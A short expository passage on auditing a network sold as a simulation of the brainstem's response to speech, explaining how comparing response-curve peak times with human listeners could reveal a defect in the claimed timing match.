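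Timing matters more directly when the audited claim is about the brain. For example, a company might sell a network as a simulation of the brainstem's response to speech, for use in designing hearing aids. An auditor could play new sounds to the network and to human listeners, and check whether the unwarped curves peak at the same times. A mismatch larger than the normal variation between listeners would be a defect, because the company claims that the network matches the brain's timing.
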